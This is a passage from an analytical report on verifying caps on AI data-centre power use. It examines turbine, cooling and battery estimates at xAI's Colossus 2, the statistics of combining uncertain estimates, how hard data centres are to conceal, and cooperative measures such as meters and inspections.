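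The state's list isn't an independent measurement either, because MZX Tech supplied the information. The satellite count shows that an outsider can count these machines accurately, and it makes it unlikely that the company left many of them out.

Estimates of capacity were slightly less accurate than the turbine counts. In mid-May, Cleanview estimated the turbines' capacity at about 1.3 GW. The list gives the 58 turbines on site a total *nameplate capacity* (the manufacturer's rating) of 1,461 MW and an expected local output of 1,387 MW. Cleanview's estimate was 11% below the nameplate capacity and 6% below the expected output. The NAACP's figure of at least 495 MW for the first 27 turbines was also closer to their expected output of 505 MW than to their nameplate capacity of 576 MW.

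Misidentifying a turbine model can cause a much larger error. Cleanview's timeline shows seven Titan 350 turbines running in Southaven in September 2025. The state's list includes no Titan 350s, but it shows seven of the smaller Titan 130s by that date. At Cleanview's ratings, seven Titan 350s would produce 245 MW and seven Titan 130s about 115 MW.

The NAACP's expert and the company also disagreed about four larger machines. She identified them as models of about 35 MW each, while the company listed them as a different model that it rates at 20 to 30 MW. The difference is at most 60 MW in total, or about 4% of the fleet.

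### What the permit exemption hid

On July 29, 2025, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality decided in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines didn't need air permits. It reasoned that each would stay on a trailer and leave within 12 months. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) argues that this conflicts with federal rules, under which a turbine can be stationary even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability". The main consequence for outside observers was that the turbines actually running had no public application.

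The permit for the plant's permanent turbines covers 41 units in three models: 17 of 16.5 MW, 16 of 35 MW and 8 of 50 MW, about 1,240 MW in total. The state took about seven months to issue it. As the NAACP points out, applicants must model the turbines' effect on air quality, and the public can review and comment on the information. If the temporary turbines had needed the same permit, outsiders would have known their models and ratings months before the first one ran.

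An observer who relied on the permit in May 2026 would have estimated that the plant had 41 turbines and a capacity of 1,240 MW, but the site had 58 turbines, none of them among the permitted 41. Almost no public documents described the turbines on site. Someone who mistakenly added the permanent turbines in the permit to the temporary ones on site would have estimated about 2,700 MW.

The state had some information because the company occasionally sent it updated lists. The NAACP's lawyers obtained some of these updates and attached them to their filings. Hardiman's *SpaceX adds more turbines as court fight continues* reported a filing that claimed 24 additional turbines, which is the difference between the counts of 33 and 57. The lawsuit thus revealed information that a permit application would have provided earlier. In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case.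 Dismissal would also end that source of documents.

In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that temporary turbines above federal emission thresholds may still need permits. Nearly two weeks later, the news outlet Floodlight filmed the Southaven plant with a thermal camera on a drone. The footage showed unpermitted turbines running, according to Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*. Earthjustice is one of the legal groups behind the lawsuit, but the heat in the images is evidence that turbines were running, whether or not they legally needed permits. Permits and inventories could not have shown which turbines were on that day.

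Much less was visible from the street. Scientific American describes black fabric on the fence and a thin line of trees, with metal stacks and shimmering exhaust above them. Neighbors could hear a constant drone despite a $7 million sound wall. Noise is a reasonable sign that a plant is running, but it would be a poor way to tell 40 turbines from 50.

Besides the list, the July agreement requires MZX Tech to report every two weeks which turbines it has permanently shut down. The company must also test the emissions of the 14 Titan 130 turbines and then monitor their temperature and pressure continuously. Those readings could show when the 14 turbines run, but these turbines make up only 13% of the total capacity of the 69. The agreement doesn't require the company to report how much gas the plant burns or how much electricity it generates.

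### The gigawatt claim

In mid-January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operating and called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Epoch AI answered that satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling. With a cooling overhead of 1.1, that much cooling would support about 320 MW of IT power.

The site's limited power supply is a second reason to reject the claim, and it doesn't depend on a cooling model. The plant's 27 turbines had a combined nameplate capacity of 576 MW, and MLGW supplied only about 0.5 MW to the Tulane Road address. Batteries could have raised the supply briefly, but the site could not have used a gigawatt continuously.

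Musk doesn't appear to have answered Epoch AI with a figure for what was running that month. The closest thing to a reply is SpaceX's stock-market filing from later in the year. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) quotes the filing as describing a first cluster of about 110,000 GPUs with "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power" and a second with 220 MW. Epoch AI dates the second cluster to April and takes "compute power" to mean the power of the GPU servers, which corresponds to 239 MW of IT power for the first cluster. On this reading, Musk's claim was about four times too high, and Epoch AI's figure of 350 MW was also well above what the servers could use, because the company had installed cooling before the chips.

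No obvious change of definition makes the claim true. Adding Colossus 1 brings the total to about 580 MW of IT power. Measured AI puts all three data centers together at about 1 GW on March 31, ten weeks after the announcement. Musk may have been describing the site as planned. In a post two weeks before the announcement, he had said that a third building would bring the company's computing capacity to almost 2 GW, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025).

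The filing also helps check an earlier cooling estimate. In an image from September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers, which it thought could support 200 MW. That is 16% less than the 239 MW of IT power it now lists for the first cluster, well within its usual margin of error. The chillers may have been enough, since the first cluster would draw only about 190 MW at 80% of its rating.

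### Three estimates for June 2026

Epoch AI's estimates for June came from three kinds of evidence:

- Company filings suggested at least 830 MW of server power.
- The cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power.
- The turbines could support about 900 MW of IT power.

These look closer than they are, because server power leaves out network equipment and other hardware. With Epoch AI's factor of 1.14, the filings imply

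> 830 MW × 1.14 = 946 MW of IT power,

and this is the figure Epoch AI lists for the site. The estimate from cooling is then 10% lower and the one from the turbines 5% lower. That is still good agreement for estimates of this kind.

The type of equipment may explain part of the shortfall in cooling. Measured AI reports that some of the units at Colossus 2 run dry for most of the year but evaporate water on the hottest days to remove more heat, so a model of dry coolers would underestimate their capacity. The company may also have used mobile chillers, which Epoch AI expects it to need for the next expansion.

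The three estimates aren't fully independent. The last 400 MW of server power comes from a passage in the filing about the next phase of expansion, and Epoch AI used the cooling and the turbines to judge whether the company had completed that phase on time. The images show that the site had enough equipment for the additional servers, but they can't show that all the servers were in place.

On June 15 the plant had 60 turbines with a nameplate capacity of 1,506 MW, about two-thirds more than the 900 MW they were supposed to support. Ordinary losses and spare units can explain nearly all of the gap, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the site was using much more power than Epoch AI thought.

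With cooling and electrical losses included, a site with 900 MW of IT power needs 1,260 MW of facility power at Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4. The turbines also produce less than their nameplate capacity. The state's list gives the expected output of all 60 as 1,432 MW, which leaves only 172 MW to spare, or about six of the 30 MW units.

That figure is for air at 59 °F (15 °C), and Memphis gets much hotter in summer. Gas turbines typically lose 0.5 to 1% of their output for each degree Celsius of warming. On a 33 °C afternoon, the 60 turbines could produce perhaps 1,170 to 1,300 MW, so there might be no spare capacity. With a peak PUE of 1.2, though, the site would need 1,080 MW and still have a small reserve.

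Measured AI puts Colossus 3 at about 250 MW of IT power, all supplied by the same plant. Epoch AI's timeline for Colossus 2 numbers the buildings without naming them, so it isn't clear whether the timeline's total includes Colossus 3. If it doesn't, the plant would have had to supply about 300 MW more, and it couldn't have run all the servers at full power on a hot day.

SpaceXAI told the court that Colossus 2 and 3 hold about 550,000 GPUs, 110,000 more than Epoch AI estimated. The filing implies about 2 kW of server power for each of the newer GPUs. If all 550,000 ran at that rating, the servers would draw 1,100 MW, which would bring total IT power to about 1,250 MW and facility power to 1,500 MW, even at a peak PUE of 1.2. The turbines' expected output was less than that. Either some of the GPUs weren't yet running, or the servers stayed below their rated power, as they usually do.

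The company then added nine turbines with 270 MW of capacity in July, which brought the plant's total to 1,776 MW. Under the agreement, 11 older turbines with 290 MW had to stop by August 28 because they had been on site for a year. The new turbines mostly replaced these, so an observer who read the July increase as 270 MW of new demand would probably have been wrong.

The June figures show how much a power cap depends on whether it measures average draw or turbine capacity. If average use was 60 to 80% of capacity, as Epoch AI finds at other sites, 946 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4 would imply an average draw of roughly 800 to 1,060 MW. The turbines' nameplate capacity was 42 to 90% higher than that, but it was a sound upper limit. SpaceXAI said in court that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines, so there was no other large source of electricity to add.

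### Checking the gas supply

Cleanview notes that Colossus 2 has no connection to a large gas pipeline, only a small domestic gas line. Taken alone, this would be hard to reconcile with more than a gigawatt of gas turbines, because at 35% efficiency the June load of 1,135 to 1,324 MW would take about 7.4 to 8.6 million cubic meters of gas a day.

If the small line could deliver 500 cubic meters of gas an hour, enough for a couple of hundred homes on a cold day, the gas would contain about 5.3 MW of heat. A turbine could turn that into less than 2 MW of electricity. The shortfall is so large that a better estimate of the line's size wouldn't change the conclusion.

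But the remark describes the data center's building in Memphis, and the turbines are in Southaven. The fuel check therefore confirms that the building must get its power from elsewhere. According to Measured AI, the plant's tax agreement mentions temporary transmission lines and permanent underground ones that carry the power across the state border.

The plant needs a large pipeline. Its permit application puts the potential emissions of the 41 permanent turbines at 6.4 million US tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year (about 5.8 million tonnes). If the turbines ran at full power all year, they would generate 10.9 million MWh and emit about 0.53 tonnes per megawatt-hour. These figures imply an efficiency of about 34% and a gas supply of roughly 8.4 million cubic meters a day.

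These figures are the most the plant could use. If its daily gas deliveries are public, they would be a better guide to average power draw than any of the turbine counts.

### Batteries, permanent turbines and a grid connection

The batteries have been harder to estimate than the turbines. At Colossus 1, Cleanview counted 119 Tesla Megapacks, which are container-sized batteries, and estimated their power at about 120 MW. Measured AI reports more than 240 at the same site and gives each about 2 MW, for a total of at least 480 MW. This total is about four times Cleanview's because the count and the power per unit are each about twice as high. Cleanview's timeline, however, gives 324 MW for 168 Megapacks, which is also close to 2 MW each.

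A satellite image from July 2026 shows 720 Megapacks at the Memphis hub, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery*. At Measured AI's ratings, they could deliver about 1,440 MW and store about 2.8 GWh. SemiAnalysis had given 5.9 GWh for Colossus 2 alone. The difference could reflect units still on order or a newer model with more storage. With a load of 1.2 GW, 2.8 GWh would last a little over two hours and 5.9 GWh almost five. Which figure is right matters to an observer worried that the owner might switch to batteries and turn off the turbines during a satellite pass.

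The permanent turbines were behind schedule. Cleanview saw none in May, and the state regulator said at least 27 were under construction as of July. The agreement attributes the delay to supply problems and allows 13 of the temporary Titan 130 turbines to stay past their 12-month limit, until the end of 2026.

If the company has kept to the agreement and installed nothing else, 58 temporary turbines with a nameplate capacity of 1,486 MW remain in early December 2026. Another 16 must stop by December 31, which would leave 42 with a capacity of 1,200 MW. The last of these can stay until July 14, 2027. An observer can use this timetable to predict what an image should show on a given date, and would have reason to ask the company for an explanation if the image differed greatly from the prediction.

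A grid connection could change the supply more than any of this. MLGW had discussed supplying Colossus 2 with between 260 MW and 1.1 GW, but the company never submitted a final request. Hardiman reported in *SpaceXAI asks for more power* that it had gone to TVA instead by August 2026. On August 20 TVA's board approved a request. TVA's announcement (2026) is one line, "Approved Load Greater than 100 megawatts", without the customer's name or the amount of power.

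The Commercial Appeal identified the customer as MZX Tech and reported that the company would build the transmission lines and transformers itself. On November 29 Musk wrote that Colossus 2 was being connected at 500 kV and would receive "almost a gigawatt of additional power". Voltgrid News found no confirmation from TVA of the voltage, the amount or a date. The public evidence is therefore consistent with any amount from just over 100 MW to almost 1,000 MW.

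Signs of a high-voltage connection had appeared earlier. By the summer, Measured AI had described a 230 to 500 kV substation in a 16,000-square-foot (about 1,500 m²) building next to Colossus 2. It thought the substation was for power from the Southaven plant, but 500 kV is far more than the company would need to carry a gigawatt for a mile. The building may hide much of the equipment from satellites, but a new overhead 500 kV line would be much easier to see.

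Musk's figure is plausible given Epoch AI's forecast of 1,531 MW of IT power by February 2027, which would require roughly 1,840 to 2,140 MW of facility power. The 41 permanent turbines and a gigawatt from the grid would provide about 2,240 MW. If the grid supplied only 100 MW, the company would need at least 500 MW from elsewhere once the temporary turbines were removed. Another possible source is an order listed by Cleanview for five large turbines with a combined capacity of 1,900 MW.

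Drawing a gigawatt from the grid would make the site stand out in EIA's hourly load data, where it has barely appeared so far. TVA's load averages roughly 18 GW, so this would be a constant increase of more than 5%, although another new customer could account for part of a rise that size. The turbines would also become less useful for estimating the site's power use, because the site could use more than they produce or keep them only as backup.

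## Checking a power cap with uncertain estimates

To enforce a power cap, a verifier has to combine several estimates of a site's power use into one figure, then decide whether it is far enough above the cap to justify an accusation. Both steps are difficult because sources that look independent often share errors, and even a good estimate can be off by 40%. Compliance with a national cap also depends on sites that nobody has found.

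### Combining the estimates at Abilene

Epoch AI settled on 147 MW of facility power per building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, after comparing six estimates of 139 to 190 MW. Some came from direct reports and others from its models. The chosen figure is below the range's midpoint of about 165 MW, so Epoch AI evidently trusted some sources more than others.

Epoch AI gives no formula for this choice, but statisticians have a standard one. Estimates of this kind tend to be wrong by a factor, not by a fixed number of megawatts, so the verifier averages their logarithms and gives each a weight proportional to

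> 1 ÷ σ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm. If 80% of estimates fall within a factor F of the true value and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, σ is ln F ÷ 1.28.

Suppose a building's cooling equipment gives an estimate of 190 MW, and 80% of such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A company document gives an estimate of 140 MW, with 80% of such estimates within a factor of 1.2. The document gets 77% of the weight, so the combined estimate is 150 MW, and 80% of such combinations would be within a factor of 1.17. A combined estimate can therefore reasonably fall near the low end of one source's range.

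The formula assumes that the errors are independent, which is often untrue. Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, published an impact report in 2024 that gave both the site's power capacity and its number of GPUs. An analyst could take one estimate from the stated power and calculate another from the GPU count. If Crusoe was describing a plan that later changed, both estimates would be wrong.

Models can share assumptions too. Estimates of facility power from cooling and from chips both multiply IT power by peak PUE. If the analyst assumes 1.4 and the true value is 1.2, both estimates are 17% too high, and comparing them won't reveal the mistake. Epoch AI also has to avoid circular reasoning between its own databases. It infers the chips at many sites from records of who owns which chips, but it worked out xAI's holdings from its analysis of xAI's data centers, so it uses only the ownership data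 that doesn't depend on its data-center analysis.

For *n* equally good estimates whose errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, the error of the average is

> σ of the average = σ × √[(1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n].

With σ = 0.26, six independent estimates reduce the error to 0.11. If the estimates have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, six reduce it only to 0.20, slightly worse than two independent estimates. Adding a hundred more with the same correlation would still do no better than two independent ones.

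If the six figures for Abilene were independent and each had the usual error, they would fall within a range this narrow only about one time in 25. The direct reports may be more accurate than the models, or the sources may share assumptions. A verifier can't tell which from the spread alone, so they shouldn't treat close agreement as proof of a small error.

A verifier gains most from combining estimates whose errors have different causes. An estimate from cooling depends on how much heat each fan removes, while one from gas deliveries depends on turbine efficiency, so a mistake about the fans doesn't affect the gas estimate. Adding up eight buildings of the same design doesn't reduce the percentage uncertainty, because any error about the design repeats in every building, and a range of 139 to 190 MW per building becomes 1,112 to 1,520 MW in total.

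### A 500 MW cap on one site

For Epoch AI's estimates of IT power, 80% of which fall within a factor of 1.4, σ is about 0.26 if the errors are *lognormal* (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). Suppose an agreement limits each site to 500 MW of IT power, and the parties want no more than a 5% chance of accusing a site that is exactly at the limit. A bell curve has 5% of its area more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the estimate has to exceed

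> 500 MW × e^(1.645 × 0.26) ≈ 770 MW.

A site that really has 770 MW would produce an estimate above this threshold only half the time. For a 90% chance of being caught, a site must have

> 770 MW × e^(1.28 × 0.26) ≈ 1,080 MW,

or more than twice the cap. With two independent estimates of equal quality, σ falls to 0.19, the threshold to about 680 MW, and the power at which a site is caught 90% of the time to about 860 MW.

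| Actual IT power of the site | Chance of an accusation with one estimate | Chance of an accusation with two independent estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 400 MW | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 500 MW | 5% | 5% |
| 600 MW | 17% | 25% |
| 770 MW | 50% | 75% |
| 860 MW | 66% | 90% |
| 1,080 MW | 90% | 99% |

If the correlation between the two estimates is 0.5, the figures are about 730 and 970 MW, so the verifier loses about half the benefit of the second estimate.

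The parties could set a lower cap to allow for this uncertainty. If they mainly want to keep sites below 1,000 MW and have only one estimate per site, they would need a cap of about 460 MW to catch a 1,000 MW site 90% of the time. This would burden owners who obey the rule, because they would have to stay below 460 MW.

Growth makes the uncertainty more serious. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A site that grew at that rate would go from 500 to 1,080 MW in about 11 months.

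The real errors could be larger than this calculation suggests, because the factor of 1.4 describes sites whose owners weren't hiding anything. An owner who put half the chillers under a roof could halve the estimate, and one who concealed the whole site would leave the verifier with no estimate.

A lognormal curve also makes very large errors look rarer than they are. With σ = 0.26, an estimate should be at least three times too high in about one in 70,000 cases. Epoch AI's first figure for Microsoft's Fairwater site was wrong by more than that, even though its database has fewer than 100 sites. Epoch AI noticed that the figure was unrealistic before relying on it, which is a good reason to have a person review any estimate before it leads to an accusation.

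Finally, the factor applies to IT power capacity, so checking a cap on facility power or average draw requires a conversion. Converting to facility power adds little error. If the true peak PUE is probably between 1.2 and 1.4, the threshold rises only from 770 to about 780 MW. Converting to average draw adds much more error, because a site with 770 MW of capacity could average less than 500 MW.

### What the cap could limit

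Epoch AI lists four sites with more than 500 MW of IT power: New Carlisle (1,037 MW), Colossus 2 (946 MW), Abilene (824 MW), and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta (636 MW). Under the single-estimate rule, a verifier could accuse the first three but not Atlanta. The fifth-largest site, DayOne's Nusajaya in Malaysia, has 473 MW of IT power. It would comply with a 500 MW cap on IT power but break a 500 MW cap on facility power, since it draws about 570 MW in total at a peak PUE of 1.2.

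IT power is hard to verify from outside because all the servers are indoors. The parties could instead limit something that an observer has a better chance of checking:

| What the cap limits | Effect of on-site generation | What the cap would wrongly catch |
|---|---|---|
| Grid import | Defeats the cap completely | Imports that pass through the site to other customers |
| Facility power | Counts toward the cap, but grid records miss it | Sites with modest computing and inefficient cooling |
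| Installed cooling | Almost none, unless the generators' waste heat drives the chillers | Sites with spare cooling or room to expand |
| Cooling and power supply together, using whichever is smaller | Counts toward the cap if the observer finds the generators | Sites with large spare capacity in both |

A cap on grid imports is the easiest to check because the utility already meters them. But it would have allowed Colossus 2 to operate at full size in June 2026, when the site ran almost entirely on turbines. It would also encourage other owners to install turbines, which would make their total consumption harder to estimate.

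A cap on facility power closes this loophole, but it penalizes inefficient cooling. If two sites each use 380 MW of IT power, the one with a peak PUE of 1.2 has 456 MW of facility power and the one with a peak PUE of 1.4 has 532 MW, so only the first would comply with a 500 MW cap.

Installed cooling is easier to see, but some owners install far more than they need. If each of the three buildings at Google Omaha has 210 MW of cooling towers, the site has about 630 MW of cooling and would exceed a 500 MW cap on cooling, even though its facility power is about 285 MW. An owner could also choose a design with little visible cooling, as Amazon often does.

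The limit would also need its own number. With a cooling overhead of 1.1, 500 MW of cooling is enough for about 455 MW of IT power. That corresponds to 545 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2 and 636 MW at 1.4.

A combined rule would avoid many false accusations by comparing the cap with either the site's cooling capacity or its total power supply (the grid connection plus on-site generation), whichever is smaller. A site can't run for long above either limit. A 450 MW site with a full grid connection and a full set of backup turbines has 900 MW of supply, but if its cooling can handle only 450 MW, it would comply with a 500 MW cap. So would a site with plenty of spare chillers but only 450 MW of supply.

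Colossus 2 shows how this rule would work with on-site generation. In January 2026 it had 576 MW of turbines but only about 350 MW of cooling, so it would have complied. By June it would have been well over the limit by either measure.

Of the four options, this combined rule is probably the best for a verifier who can't enter the site. To get around it, an owner would have to hide enough cooling or power equipment to bring the visible total below the cap. The rule still catches some innocent sites. A 450 MW site with 20% spare capacity in both cooling and supply would count as 540 MW, and its owner would have to remove or disconnect some equipment. Because the rule limits what a site could use, it also restricts owners who never intended to run everything at once.

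### A national total

Splitting a training run among several sites could get around a cap on each site. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing a run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 data centers with 5,000 each. Each site would need only about 6 MW. They expect such distributed training to become practical, and argue that a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford it even if it cost 30% more than training in one place. A national cap would apply to the combined power use of all 20 sites, but the verifier would have to find them to check it.

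For known sites, the national total is easier to estimate than each site's power use, because some errors cancel. With 20 sites of 500 MW and independent errors, the standard deviation of the 10 GW total is about 6%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because the verifier uses the same cooling model everywhere, the standard deviation is about 14%.

Unknown sites matter much more. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. The sites in the database have 15.1 GW of IT power. If the rest of the world's AI computing uses power at the same rate, the global total would be

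> 15.1 GW ÷ 0.46 ≈ 33 GW,

but anything from 19 to 50 GW would fit the interval. The sites outside the database could therefore use between 4 and 35 GW. This is only a rough conversion, because older chips use more power for the same amount of computing. The figures are also global, and coverage is probably better in the United States, where most of the sites in the database are located.

Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly covers those that opened in 2024 or later, so many of the data centers it leaves out may be easy to find. The 46% therefore doesn't measure the success rate of searches for hidden data centers. A government with more analysts could presumably cover far more.

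Each new site seems to add less to the share of the world's AI computing that Epoch AI's data covers. In November 2025, the data covered 13 sites with about 15% of the total. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44%, and ten more sites have since raised that to 46%. The first 13 sites added an average of more than one percentage point each, the next 73 about 0.4, and the last ten about 0.2. The comparison is loose, since the world's total was growing and the uncertainty is far larger than two points. But it fits Epoch AI's warning that many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

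Those smaller sites are also harder to classify. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW. The mines also draw a steady load all day. A verifier who mistook all of them for AI data centers would overstate the US total by about 10 GW. The agreement could cap all data centers instead, but that would restrict much ordinary computing. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that more than 80% of data-center power went to uses other than AI.

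Chip records give a tighter limit on what might be hidden. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that analysts can trace 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. They think many of the remaining 4.5 million are also traceable, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. At 1 to 1.6 kW each, a million H100s would use 1 to 1.6 GW, enough for 100 to 160 sites of 10 MW. That is a large amount of hidden power use, but far less than the 35 GW that the coverage figures alone would allow.

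A national cap would be easier to verify if it excluded sites below a certain size, for example by counting only those above 10 MW. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as a precedent. That treaty didn't ban underground nuclear tests, because they were difficult to detect. However, a 10 MW threshold would make the 20 small clusters in Scher and Thiergart's example legal, even though they use about 120 MW between them.

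### How hard it is to hide a data center

Researchers disagree about how much observers can achieve without the owner's help. Part of the disagreement is about site size, since methods that reveal a gigawatt site may miss a 6 MW one.

On an optimistic view, gigawatt sites are too conspicuous to hide. Epoch AI estimates that a site costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. At the large sites it tracked in 2025, owners took or expected to take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. During that time, observers can use free satellite images to follow the land clearing and construction, and the chillers are hard to miss once they arrive. While looking for a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI found others by accident, belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

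These owners were building openly, though, and Epoch AI often had a lead. It found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that the company was building there, then recognized a design it had seen in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists thinks satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers without such a lead, because even very large ones can look like ordinary industrial buildings.

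*An International Agreement* gives more optimistic estimates, though they cover detection by intelligence services as well as satellites. It rates sites with 100,000 chips as easy to find, those with 10,000 as probably easy, and those with 1,000 as uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten broadly agree when the owner isn't hiding anything. If the owner is actively concealing a site, they think nobody can rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, or about 10 to 160 MW. A 500 MW site is well above that range, so the optimists are probably right that a verifier would notice it. Their case is weaker if they also expect the verifier to tell 500 MW from 800 MW.

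Servers placed under the sea would not need chillers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a government could hide 100,000 H100s this way. It concludes that cooling would be easy and that an undersea cable could supply the necessary 150 to 200 MW. A thermal satellite would probably not detect the warm water unless the site was shallow and calm.

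Repairs would be a much bigger problem. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and technicians can't reach a sealed capsule on the seabed to replace a failed part. The main capsule in Microsoft's underwater experiment used 240 kW, so it would take more than 600 of that size to reach 150 MW.

Building an underwater site would also attract attention. Teague and colleagues estimate that only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which requires similar skills, and that perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables. Those ships normally broadcast their positions. They consider an underwater site less likely than one underground or disguised as another kind of industrial facility.

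This example supports the more cautious view that images are useful as one layer of verification among several. An owner who defeats one method may become more exposed to another. Baker and colleagues note that a government hiding a data center underwater might have to hire one of the few companies experienced in such work, and that the company's employees could report it. Similarly, Koopmanschap and Barten argue that power records may still show a suspicious draw at a disguised building, and that images may still show cooling at a site with its own generators.

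Combining methods works best when they fail independently. If images and power records each missed half of all hidden sites independently, only a quarter would escape both. But an owner trying to hide a site might evade both methods by disguising the building and running its own generators. If the two methods missed mostly the same sites, the verifier would still miss nearly half of all hidden sites. A third source, such as gas deliveries or employees, would then be more valuable than better images.

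Scher and Thiergart make the strongest argument that outside observation is too weak by itself. A government could run many small clusters without using the grid, and the US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors large enough to power such a cluster. They argue that tracking chips from the factory is easier because fewer than 20 plants can make them.

This is a convincing objection to checking a national total from outside. It matters much less for a 500 MW cap on individual sites, because a 6 MW cluster doesn't violate that cap. One could still object that the cap fails to limit AI, but that is a problem with the policy, not the measurement.

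### What cooperation would add

An agreement can make the verifier's job easier by giving the parties four duties as well as a limit.

*Declarations* would require each party to list its data centers, with their locations, cooling equipment, generators and grid connections. The verifier could then treat any large undeclared site as a violation without proving how many megawatts it uses. Knowing the model of each chiller would also prevent mistakes like the one at Fairwater. The verifier could catch false declarations by comparing the listed equipment with images, permits and fuel deliveries.

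A declared total is less useful by itself. If an owner declares 480 MW and a single outside estimate gives 700 MW, the verifier can't reject the declaration at the 5% standard, because that would require an estimate above about 740 MW.

*Bans on concealment* have a precedent in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which prohibited deliberate concealment that interfered with verification by national technical means. A similar rule for data centers could forbid operators to cover chillers, hide generators inside other buildings, or shut down turbines when a satellite passes. The verifier could then object to a new roof over the chillers without first estimating the site's power use.

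Intent to conceal would be hard to prove. The owner might say that a substation is indoors to reduce noise, or that new insulation saves energy, as may be true at Yongbyon. The 1972 treaty avoided some of these arguments by not requiring changes to existing construction practices. A data-center agreement could be more specific, listing the equipment that must remain visible and requiring owners to explain exceptions in advance.

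*Load-side meters* would reduce the error most. They sit between the site's power sources and its servers and cooling equipment, so they record electricity from the grid, turbines and batteries alike. Suppose their readings have a standard deviation of 1%, a larger error than is typical of a utility-grade meter. For a 500 MW cap, the accusation threshold would be about 508 MW, and a site using 515 MW would be caught 90% of the time. With one outside estimate, a site would have to use 1,080 MW to be caught that often.

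Meters would also allow a cap on average draw, which can't be measured from images. They don't have to reveal much about what the chips are doing. A second-by-second record might show when a training run starts or stops, but an hourly average is enough to enforce a power cap. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise verification of AI computing could require millions of sensors, one for every chip. A power cap would need only a few meters on each site's main supply lines.

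An owner could still bypass the meters with a hidden cable or generator, so outside estimates would remain useful as a check. If the meters showed 480 MW at a site with enough visible cooling for 1,000 MW, the verifier would have good reason to look for one.

*Inspections* would let the verifier look for that cable. Inspectors could also read the rating plates on chillers, transformers and generators, test the meters, and see which units the owner has disconnected. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks the design of nuclear facilities during construction. In a data center, inspectors could look for hidden rooms before the builders close the walls.

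If an outside estimate leads only to an inspection, the verifier can also accept more false alarms. Allowing a 20% chance of inspecting a site that is exactly at the 500 MW cap lowers the threshold from 770 to about 620 MW. A site using about 870 MW would then have a 90% chance of triggering an inspection, which is nearly the same improvement as a second independent estimate would give. The extra inspections would not be a heavy burden, because few sites are this large. Epoch AI's database has only four above 500 MW of IT power and one just below.

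Governments may refuse to admit foreign inspectors to sites that handle military or intelligence work, but a limited inspection could still help. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspectors to monitor the perimeter of certain missile factories for up to 13 years and to weigh or X-ray some departing vehicles, without entering the buildings. *An International Agreement* says that similar monitoring of a data center's power and heat would provide only clues about what its chips are doing. But meters on every power line entering the perimeter might be enough to check a power cap, if inspectors could also check for generators inside.

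None of these measures helps much with a site that nobody suspects. A national cap would still need chip tracking, intelligence work and employees willing to report violations. Baker and colleagues note that OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, not counting Microsoft's staff, so a secret project of that size would involve many possible informants. They expect that number to fall as AI takes over more of the engineering, but people may still have to build the data center and maintain its equipment.
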